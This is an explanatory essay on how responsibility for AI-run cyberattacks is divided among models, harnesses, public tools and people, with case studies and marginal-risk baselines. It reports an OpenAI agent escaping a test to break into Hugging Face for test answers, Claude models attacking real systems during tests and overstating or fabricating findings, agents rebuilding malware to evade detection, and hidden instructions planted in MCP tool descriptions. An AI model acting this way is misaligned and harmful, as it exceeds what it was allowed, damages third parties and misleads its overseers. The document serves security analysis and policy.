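# Dividing Responsibility for Harm Between an AI Model and the Public Tools It Uses

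## The parts of an AI-run attack and what attribution means

An AI-run attack is a cyberattack in which an AI system, rather than a person, picks most of the steps and carries them out through other software. Much of that software is ordinary, such as network scanners and password crackers, which are older than today's language models and which security staff use to test their own systems. When such an attack succeeds, victims, courts and legislators have to work out how much of the harm to attribute to the AI model and how much to the tools. Dividing responsibility in this way is one meaning of "attribution".

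Two cases come up often. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude models in a 2025 spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations. In July 2026, during a test, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, without being told to.

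### Model, harness, tool and agent

Suppose a technician asks an AI agent to list the machines on her own office network and note any that need updating.

The model is a trained system that reads and writes text and cannot access the network by itself. The code around it, called the harness, sends it the technician's request and a description of the available tools, including a network scanner. The model writes a request for a scan. The harness checks that its rules allow this, runs the scanner and receives a list of twelve machines, one of them a printer with very old software. It adds the list to the model's input and calls the model again. The model then writes a request for a different tool, which looks up the printer in a public catalogue of known flaws. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit and stops.

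A model running in a harness in this way is an agent. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that a language model alone is not an agent because it has no lasting loop of action. They argue that anyone who attributes an action to an agent must first identify the acting system, which is the model and harness together. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, compares the model to a draft horse and the harness to the straps that tie it to the cart. His definition is stricter than most because it requires a harness to include at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. A definition without this requirement suits attacks better, since an attacker may well remove the controls.

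The scanner and the harness need a way to communicate, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common one. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes it as an open standard that replaces separate, purpose-built connections. A developer puts a data source or tool behind an MCP server, and any application with an MCP client can connect to it. In the office example, the scanner would sit behind the server, and the harness would contain the client.

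The harness can greatly affect how an agent performs, although most of the evidence comes from programming tasks rather than attacks. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 tasks in which the same Claude model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not hold computing effort equal. In a more controlled comparison, which kept the model and the 169 tasks fixed, changing a package of harness settings raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. Harnesses may affect an agent's danger as much as its skill. Gertler and colleagues also relay a preliminary OpenAI finding that its models' tendency to break into systems outside a test can fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and system prompt. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that harness code changes much faster than developers retrain models, so an update can alter an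 agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. An investigator who records only the model's name therefore omits much of what determines the agent's behaviour.

### The parties behind the parts

Each part has people behind it.

| Party | Role | In the scanning example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Wants the harm and directs the agent towards it | Someone who aims the agent at another firm's network |
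| Model developer | Trains the model and releases it or sells access | The company whose servers answer each call to the model |
| Deployer | Sets up the agent and puts it to work | The technician, who picks the tools and permissions |
| Harness author | Writes the loop, the rules and the tool connections | The maker of the agent software |
| Tool author | Writes a tool | The programmers of the scanner |
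| Tool host | Distributes a tool or runs it as a service | The download site, or whoever runs the MCP server |
| Victim | Suffers the harm | The owner of the scanned network, if the scan was hostile |

One person or company can fill several of these roles. An attacker who sets up his own agent is also its deployer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and deployer. CyberStrikeAI shows why the harness author, the party most easily overlooked, matters. In SC Media's *AI didn't reinvent hacking, but tools like CyberStrikeAI sure changed it*, Klaas Meinke of the security firm Hadrian describes it as a free package, built mostly by one person, that joins more than a hundred existing security tools into a single AI-run workflow. Its author did not train a model. Researchers counted at least 21 internet addresses running it over five weeks in early 2026.

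Sometimes the attacker is a tool's author or host, and the deployer may be a victim. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious MCP servers that look legitimate to an agent but contain hidden instructions in their tool descriptions.

### Four questions, and a fifth that sounds the same

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* recounts a case from Australia in which a user asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class.

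If the allegation is right, the agent carried out the act, which logs could confirm or refute. The user's request, the model's choice of method, the permissions that let it send commands, and the weakness in the booking system all helped cause the harm. The other customer's booking was also a cause, since without it there was no one to bump, but that customer did nothing wrong.

A cause of harm need not be a fault. Blame depends on what people and organisations knew and what they should have done. For example, the user may have expected the agent to watch for cancellations, or the developer may have seen earlier break-ins of this sort and shipped the model anyway.

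The law can order a company to pay for harm without finding it at fault. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence. Anat Lior, another law professor, thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host and deploy models when their choices contribute to the harm. Conversely, a criminal who carries most of the blame may pay nothing if no court can reach them.

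Security specialists use "attribution" more narrowly, to mean identifying the attacker. Anthropic's investigators linked the 2025 campaign to China partly through overlaps with earlier operations and partly through small clues, such as activity during office hours and a pause on a Chinese holiday. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents. Investigators place distinctive content where a suspect agent will read it, then ask the company hosting the model to search its logs for that content. When this works, it identifies the account running the agent, but it does not show whether the model or the scanner mattered more.

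The July 2026 break-in shows that investigators can make progress on one of these inquiries without answering another. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 recorded events to describe how the intruder got in and moved about, but it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. The announcement did not change the record of the break-in, but it identified a company to which questions of blame and payment could be directed.

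### Old tools, new model

Two opposed arguments try to settle the division between model and tools at a stroke.

One argument is that everything new in these attacks came from the model, because the tools had been public for years and attacks of this kind appeared only after the model arrived. Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign lends this some support. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and Anthropic concluded that cyber capability increasingly comes from orchestrating such commodity resources rather than from technical innovation.

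The opposite argument is that the tools did the damage and the model added little, since it only produced text. A scanner found the machines and a password cracker recovered the passwords, and both would have worked the same way for a human operator. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, came close to this position in a post quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He dismissed the techniques in Anthropic's report as "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections".

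A bank deposit box opens only when both of its keys are turned, and the bank's key has hung for years on an open hook where anyone could borrow it. A thief copies the customer's key, turns the copy and then the bank's key, and empties the box. Someone could attribute the whole theft to the copied key, because the bank's key had hung there harmlessly until the copy was made, or to the bank's key, because it turned last and released the bolt. But removing either key would have prevented the whole theft, so if each key's share is the loss its removal would have prevented, the shares add up to twice the actual loss.

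Both arguments are partly right. The dates explain what changed, which matters to a legislator who wants to know why attacks are rising now, and the damage shows where a defender could have stepped in. But neither fact establishes how much of the harm to attribute to the model or to the tools. The argument from dates also credits the model with the work of the harness. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that humans built the framework around Claude and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

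The parts of a real attack can also be easier to replace than the keys to a deposit box. A skilled person can run a scanner without a model. A model can sometimes write a program to replace a missing tool, and in the July case OpenAI's models found and used previously unknown flaws. How much a part matters therefore depends on what could have replaced it.

The but-for test asks whether the harm would have happened without a given part. Both keys pass because the theft required each of them. The answer can depend on how broadly the part is defined. Without one particular scanner, the attacker would download another and the harm would still happen, but without any scanner the attack might well stall. The second scanner is a substitute, meaning another model, tool or human skill that could have done the same work. Models have substitutes too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it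 odd that Chinese state hackers would use a major American model when they have access to private ones. If she is right about that access, the attackers may have needed a capable model but not Claude specifically. When two substitutes are both at work and either would have been enough, neither passes the but-for test, a defect that formal causal tests are meant to fix.

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with a part than with the best alternative open to that actor. Klein estimated that the 2025 campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. A state intelligence service can presumably find ten people, so the model mostly saved it money and time, and much of the spying might have happened anyway. A lone amateur has no such team and might be unable to attack at all without the same model. It therefore makes little sense to speak of a model's uplift without saying for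 whom. Even for the 2025 attackers, the uplift is known only roughly. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, complained that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had truly sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling".

### When nobody ordered the attack

In the 2025 campaign, humans chose the targets, so the harm was directed. Undirected harm comes from an agent that no one told to attack, and the best-known example is the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had loosened their usual safeguards for the test. The agent escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that "no human directed the attack."

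Experts disagreed about what to call this. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in effect that hacking another company was never an acceptable way to do the task. They disagree less than it seems, because Woodward is talking about the goal, which people set, and Hobbhahn is talking about the means, which nobody approved.

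Some cases fall in between. Also in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* recounts that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. People had ordered an attack, but they thought the target was imaginary. The false briefing does not fully explain the models' behaviour, because when Anthropic edited one transcript to include clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even though it recognised that actual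 damage had become more likely. The company called its models' behaviour misaligned, but noted that they never strayed from the exercises they had been given.

Chocron and colleagues similarly distinguish intentional from unintentional harm. They specify that the distinction concerns the operator's intent, not how bad the harm is or whether the operator must answer for it, but it still changes the inquiry. If there is a human attacker, most of the blame clearly falls on that person, and the hard part is deciding how much is left for everyone else. Otherwise, attention turns immediately to those who trained the model, set it running and were supposed to contain it.

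In either case the work follows much the same order. An investigator first has to reconstruct the campaign, because there is nothing to compare until the record shows which part did what. The next step is to choose a comparison, such as the same attacker with no AI or with a weaker model. Both steps must come before anyone can measure what a part added, by removing it and running the task again, or try to divide an effect that several parts produced jointly. Courts then use the results to decide whether the model developer is liable, whether a tool's author or host is, and how to split the damages. Rules on agents' access to tools, and restrictions on tools or models themselves, come last, because a legislator needs some idea of what a restriction would have prevented.

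## Establishing who did what in a campaign

A record of contributions lists the stages of a campaign and what the people, the model, the harness and the tools did in each. The 2025 spying campaign is a good first example because Anthropic's published account of it is divided into stages. Anthropic labels the group responsible GTG-1002, and the label also refers to the campaign.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it. The roughly thirty targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators misrepresented their purpose to Claude and split the work into pieces that looked harmless on their own.

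### GTG-1002 stage by stage

The table condenses Anthropic's account, except for the first row, which comes from Jacob Klein's interview with CyberScoop. The times come from two worked examples, one of breaking into a system and one of copying a database. Anthropic lists the public tools for the campaign as a whole, so their placement in the last column is partly guesswork.

| Stage | Humans | Model | Harness | Public tools |
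|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Built the harness and connected the tools | No role reported | Did not yet exist | Supplied the core toolkit |
| Choosing targets | Entered each target | Almost no role | Started Claude on several targets at once | No role reported |
| Mapping networks | Gave general direction | Listed systems, login methods and possible weaknesses | Linked Claude to a browser and other tools | Network scanners |
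| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) | Found a flaw, then wrote, tested and used attack code (1–4 hours) | Passed commands to testing machines and returned the results | Testing frameworks, program-analysis tools |
| Collecting passwords and spreading | Reviewed stolen passwords and authorised their use on sensitive systems | Extracted passwords and tried them across the network | Kept track of progress between sessions | Password crackers |
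| Taking data | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value (2–6 hours) | Combined results from many sessions | Database tools |
| Recording and handing over | Apparently passed access to other teams | Wrote up the attack throughout | Kept the campaign's state so that work could resume | No role reported |

The group used mostly open-source tools and put its custom work into integration. It set up several specialised MCP servers that let Claude run commands on remote machines, control a browser, analyse code and check whether an attack had worked. Anthropic's stages begin when an operator enters a target, so they leave out the preparation, which Klein considered the hardest part. Much of the work in the harness column was done by people in advance.

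Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results. An investigator who recovers Claude's campaign notes also needs to check them against the targets' own logs before entering anything in the table as a success.

### What the 80 to 90% figure measures

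Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own and that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Anthropic inferred this from the pace of operations, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At its busiest, the system sustained several operations a second, which no person could do by hand.

Anthropic published no formula for the estimate, and the result depends on the unit chosen. In the two worked examples, the human reviews take up between 1% and 14% of the combined time. A count of important decisions would give the humans a much larger share. The estimate covers tactical work, so it presumably leaves out most of the engineering behind the harness.

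Whatever the unit, the result measures shares of work, not causation. Claude needed an operator's approval to use its attack code, so the operator's few minutes of work were a but-for cause, just as Claude's hours were. Shares of work add up to 100% because of how they are calculated, but causal shares need not, as the deposit box showed. Much of the work was also unsuccessful, since attempts against about thirty targets produced only a handful of confirmed intrusions.

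Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a campaign in which an AI agent's work caused almost none of the harm. The agent ran on the DeepSeek model in an open-source harness and was given its task by a Chinese-speaking operator. It searched for exposed systems, gave up on one kind of software when its attacks failed, compared ten product families, chose one as its next target and downloaded public attack code for it. None of its attacks succeeded. The operator, working by hand with ordinary scripts, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems.

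Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours' worth of targeting analysis in minutes. Measured by share of work, the model contributed far more than the operator, yet all the confirmed harm came from the operator's manual work. Even the attribution to manual work is not quite certain, because Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, in the folders for developing attacks, and no chat logs survived. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise treats autonomy and harm separately. Several of the most serious compromises in that report came from operations in which a human directed every step.

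### The missing indicators

Outsiders could check very little of the GTG-1002 account. Kevin Beaumont, who had called the techniques off-the-shelf, also complained that the report had "no indicators of compromise". Such indicators are technical traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly.

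This is a fair answer to the charge that defenders had nothing to act on, at least for defenders in that group. It does not help anyone else verify the account. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, draws on Anthropic's report, so it is not an independent source.

Published indicators would probably have settled less than the dispute suggests. They can confirm that an intrusion happened and connect it to others, but a network address does not show whether a person or a model chose the next step. Jen Easterly's criticism was more relevant, because she wanted prompts, code samples and failures, and asked how often humans had to intervene. Anthropic has since included indicators for several of the cases in its September 2026 report.

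### What each party can see

Evidence about an agent is spread across several places, and usually nobody holds all of it. Chocron and colleagues describe an "observability gap" between the company that hosts the model and whoever investigates for the victim.

The model developer can log the text that goes into and comes out of the model, along with the time, session and account. A network scan appears in those logs only as the command the model wrote and whatever output the harness sent back. The developer does not see what the attacker does by hand or with another company's model. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which one person used Claude for the hands-on work and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. The analysis then produced new tasks for Claude, and neither developer could have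 followed the whole loop from its own logs.

The victim sees traffic, logins and commands on its own machines. From its log of the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face separated real damage from decoys and found that the intruder's harness appeared to be built for security research, but it could not identify the model. The log was full of attack commands, so the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests to analyse it. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

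A tool's author usually can't see how an attacker uses it, because a downloaded scanner runs on the attacker's computer and normally sends no report back. Whoever runs an online tool is more likely to have a record of its use. The agent in the Unit 42 case repeatedly queried FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and FOFA's operator presumably recorded those searches.

The fullest record is often on the attacker's own machine. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* notes that programs such as Claude Code and Codex leave prompt logs on the computers where people run them. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) adds that an agent's session files can contain the user's requests, file paths and commands, and that its settings can show whether it was allowed to run commands without asking first.

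In the Mexican case, researchers recovered a record of this kind, with 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands executed by the AI across 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. The prompt count understates the human contribution, because the attacker had saved a file of techniques that the harness loaded at the start of every session. A step that no prompt requested may therefore still have come from a person. No comparably concrete record is public for GTG-1002.

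Session files also contain little evidence of what happened after a breach. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a case in which the recovered sessions documented all 14 breaches. The attacker had asked for ways to make money from the stolen data and eventually got a list, but the logs contained nothing to confirm that any of the methods had worked.

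Check Point Research notes that attackers' mistakes or monitoring by model companies, rather than the victims' own defences, exposed all the operations in its digest. Hugging Face, which caught its intruder two months later, is an exception. The published cases therefore probably over-represent careless attackers and models that a company hosts and monitors.

### An outside account and a custom toolkit

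Investigators can sometimes build a good record without the model developer. Amazon's security team did so in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026). FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control the traffic into an organisation's network. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, or perhaps a small group, got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. The attacker entered through management pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, and did not exploit any flaw in the devices. This suggests that some records need a further column for the victim's defences.

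Amazon's investigators found a publicly accessible server on which the attacker had left AI-written attack plans, victims' configurations and the source code of custom programs. The attacker's notes recorded failures against patched services and closed ports. Amazon concluded that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks and moved on to easier victims. A model company might see the plans in its logs without learning how they turned out.

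Amazon could see much less of what the models did. Part of its evidence that AI had written the programs was their style, such as comments that only repeated a function's name. It reported the use of at least two commercial AI services but did not name them. According to Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600 Fortinet devices*, other researchers identified them as Claude and DeepSeek. Assured (2026) describes another component, a custom MCP server called ARXON, which fed data from victims' networks to the models and obtained step-by-step attack plans from them. Amazon's post does not mention ARXON, so an investigator who relied only on the post would miss an important part of the harness.

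GTG-20006 is the opposite kind of case, because the model's developer, Anthropic, reported it and the toolkit was custom. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation, consistent with public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operation's tools included two families of Windows malware, a kit for attacking phones, a program that stole passwords from browsers and a platform for phishing (tricking people into giving up access).

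AI agents checked whether security products had detected the malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The human operator intervened mainly to refine the instructions for these workflows.

Almost no public tools appear in this campaign, although the group did use an open-source library to automate WhatsApp. The model also kept rewriting the tools, which makes its contribution harder to separate from theirs. The record of a campaign like this has to include who wrote each version of a program as well as who ran it. Otherwise, damage done by malware that Claude rebuilt would be attributed to the tools, as if an outside programmer had supplied it.

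Anthropic's account has some outside support. Microsoft had reported in July 2026 on the same method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi. However, readers depend on Anthropic for what Claude did.

### Stolen keys and the wrong customer

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the customer to the model company. Anyone who copies the key can make requests in that customer's name. Anthropic says a thief gains something to sell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

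In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between keys and blended the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic. The attacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their list. In a separate case, criminals stole a key during one break-in and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, so on paper those attacks came from the first victim.

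The developer's log still accurately records what the model did in such cases, but the account name does not identify the person who was using it. An investigator who relies only on the account name will accuse a customer who at worst left a key exposed, which may be careless but is a different fault from hacking. Network addresses, requests at unusual hours and the customer's own record of its requests could help separate the customer's activity from the intruder's, though this is harder when the two are mixed.

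Intermediaries can make it harder to establish who used which model. The operator in the Unit 42 case reached Claude Code and Codex through a third-party proxy. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had nevertheless flagged and disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign. Anthropic found a reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. An attacker who bought from such a reseller could leave behind files that name the wrong model, and an investigator would have little reason to doubt them.

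### Records and identifiers that would help

Many of these gaps arise because the records exist but are not linked. A shared identifier would link them. The harness would assign one to each run and attach it to every model request and tool call, and the companies receiving those requests and calls would store it. Each log entry would also need the time, the versions of the model, harness and tool, the command and its result, and any human approval. An investigator could then fill in most of a stage table directly from the logs and later replay parts of the run to test possible causes.

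An honest deployer could do all of this, and it would be most useful when nobody ordered the attack. A criminal can leave the number out or delete the log. The operator in the Unit 42 case had turned off local storage of Codex's responses and emptied folders after use. Turning off local storage had no effect on OpenAI's own safety logs. Records like these are the ones to rely on in hostile campaigns, because the attacker can't reach them.

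Chocron and colleagues propose a tracing method that uses planted content and needs no help from the agent's operator. The simplest version uses a unique string, such as an invented reference number, and a record of when the agent read it. This works well if the operator is not trying to hide, but an attacker can defeat it by having software reword everything before the model reads it.

A second version therefore uses combinations of ordinary features, such as a page's purpose, layout and style. The investigator secretly picks five from a longer list, and the company looks for sessions that contain most of them. In tests with a hacking agent, requiring at least four of the five features identified 96% of the marked sessions. When the attacker knew the full list and rewrote every feature it could find, the rate fell to 71%. For chat agents, the same tactic cut the rate from 96% to 19%.

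The hacking test also wrongly matched 3.6% of unmarked sessions, based on a sample of only 150. At that rate, if 10,000 sessions were active at the time, the company would have about 360 false matches to rule out, so a match can only be treated as a lead. A match also identifies only an account, so if the attacker used a stolen key, it would lead the investigator to the key's owner. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, no company has a log to search.

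## Choosing what to compare the campaign with

To work out how much the model mattered, an investigator has to compare the campaign with a hypothetical alternative, called the baseline, such as the same attackers going after the same targets without AI. Even a complete record of the campaign does not provide this comparison. The model's contribution can be large relative to one baseline and negligible relative to another, so a claim like "AI doubled the damage" means little without a stated baseline.

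### Five baselines for one attack

Suppose an agent built on a commercial model uses a scanner, a password cracker and other public tools to attack 40 companies in a month, and breaches 12. The table shows how many companies the attacker might have breached in the same month under five baselines. The numbers are imaginary. The amateur has $500 to spend, and the crew of experienced criminals has $50,000.

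| Baseline | Amateur | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 0 | 6 |
| The developer's previous model, same tools | 5 | 9 |
| An open-weight model, same tools | 7 | 10 |
| The same model, no specialised tools | 8 | 11 |
| The same tools, run by skilled people hired for the job | Cannot afford it | 11 |

With no AI as the baseline, AI accounts for all 12 of the amateur's breaches but only six of the crew's. The previous model is a better baseline for judging a new release, and against it the new model added seven breaches for the amateur and three for the crew. If the developer had refused service, the attacker could have switched to an open-weight model. An open-weight baseline therefore shows roughly how many breaches refusal could have prevented, which is five for the amateur and two for the crew.

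Taking away the specialised tools measures their contribution rather than the model's. Without them, the amateur would have made only four fewer breaches and the crew one fewer, because the model can write rough replacements. The amateur's figures for AI and for tools add up to 16, more than the 12 actual breaches, just as the shares of the two deposit-box keys added up to more than the loss.

The crew would have done almost as well with hired specialists as with the model. The amateur could not have paid specialists, so hiring them was never a real alternative for him. A legislator may still want to know that the attack did not strictly require AI.

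Uplift, the gain over the actor's best alternative, can be calculated from the table. If H is the number of breaches with the commercial model and H(a) is the number under alternative a, then

uplift = H − max H(a),

where the maximum covers only alternatives that replace the model and that the actor could really have used. The amateur's best alternative is the open-weight model, so his uplift is 12 − 7 = 5. The crew's is the hired specialists, so its uplift is 12 − 11 = 1. A critic of the developer could say that AI caused 12 breaches and the developer could say that its model added five, and both would have the amateur's arithmetic right.

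Money and time change which alternatives are available. If the amateur inherited enough to hire the same specialists, his uplift would fall to one. If the crew had only a week before its targets fixed a flaw, it might not have time to hire anyone, and its best alternative would be the open-weight model. If the crew had six months, it might breach all 12 companies without AI, and the model's contribution would be the time it saved.

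Real estimates of the no-AI baseline are rougher. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical rates of similar events and adjusts them with incident reports and expert review. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach to cybercrime and builds separate scenarios, such as a ransomware attack on a small business, for attackers of different ability. This baseline presumably gets harder to estimate every year, as fewer attackers work without AI.

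A comparison with what would have happened without AI also works poorly when nobody ordered the attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no ordinary baseline. Without AI, nobody would have broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get the answers to a test, but that isn't informative. Comparing the break-in with the same test run on another model, or on the same models with their usual safeguards in place, would be more useful.

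### The marginal-risk framework

Much of this reasoning goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). To settle arguments about releasing open-weight models, the paper proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The framework has six steps. An analyst describes the threat, including the attacker's resources, then the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then assesses the evidence of added risk and how easy it is to defend against, and finally states the uncertainties and assumptions.

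Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it cannot show an increase in risk on its own.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails. Defenders could run the same tools first and pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search with open models, so they judged the marginal risk to be low. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have improved so much since early 2024 that this judgment is probably out of date, though the method still applies.

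An investigator looking back at a single campaign can reuse most of the framework. The steps on defences are easy to skip, but they often determine the result. In the FortiGate campaign, a second login step would have stopped many of the intrusions whether or not the attacker used AI, so a baseline has to specify the victims' defences as well as the attacker's tools.

AI companies soon took up marginal risk in their safety policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies at the time allowed them to relax safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. The argument is that an attacker would use the competitor's model instead.

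Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally sensible but doubt this use of it. For total misuse to stay the same, attackers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The last condition was not met in the breach of the Mexican agencies, where the attacker combined Claude with GPT-4.1.

Comparing each model with its competitors can also make every contribution look small. Suppose three models would each, independently, give an attacker an 80% chance of success. With all three available, the chance that at least one works is 99.2%. Without one of them it is still 96%, so each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds only 3.2 percentage points. Meta's 2025 policy set an even stricter test. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular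 model", so if two models could each enable the scenario, neither would reach it.

A similar problem arises when each new model is compared only with earlier ones. If each model raises the number of successful attacks by 10% over the last, every release looks tolerable, but after ten releases there are about 2.6 times as many attacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope for open-weight releases. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the same criticism of companies' cyber thresholds, and adds that they often don't make clear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers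 are inconsistent about which they mean.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, goes further and objects to making marginal risk an institutional concept, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. This worry is reasonable for release decisions, because people have to live with the total risk. It applies less to an investigator, who can't estimate a model's contribution without a comparison. The investigator can avoid much of the problem by reporting two comparisons, one with no AI, to show what AI as a whole added, and one with the other available models, to show what this model added.

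Those other models should be the ones available to an attacker on the day of the attack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm an open-weight model can do later, because users can retrain it and weaken its protections.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's September 2026 report defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and examines it in terms of speed, scale and depth. Comparing the campaign with one that used no AI gives a different result from comparing it with the attacker's best alternative. An attacker whom Anthropic turns away can use another company's model, and public attack frameworks such as PentAGI supply much of the harness.

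The report has plenty of evidence about speed and scale. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Depth presumably covers how far attackers get into a system and how specialised their work is. A Chinese-speaking espionage group, GTG-10007, used Claude to take apart network device software around the clock, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month.

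All of these figures describe operations with AI. For operations without it, Anthropic mostly offers its judgement that such campaigns would previously have required teams of operators. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether a given attacker could have assembled a team. Two of GTG-10007's operators were undergraduates, but using an ordinary student as the baseline would overstate the uplift, because one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

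Greater speed also doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. A theft that takes three hours harms the victim no more than one that takes three days, unless somebody would have noticed the slower one on the second day.

Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. It argues that AI has cut the cost of attacks while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged, which makes more targets worth attacking. If so, much of the uplift consists of additional victims. An investigator who asks only how one breach would have gone without AI could miss this, because the attacker might otherwise never have targeted that company.

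### Why ARiES adds instead of multiplying

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who are Anthropic staff, tried to measure how dangerous an AI-assisted attacker is. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing ones with enough detail to classify. They gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm the actor wanted, and how serious the actual or possible impact was.

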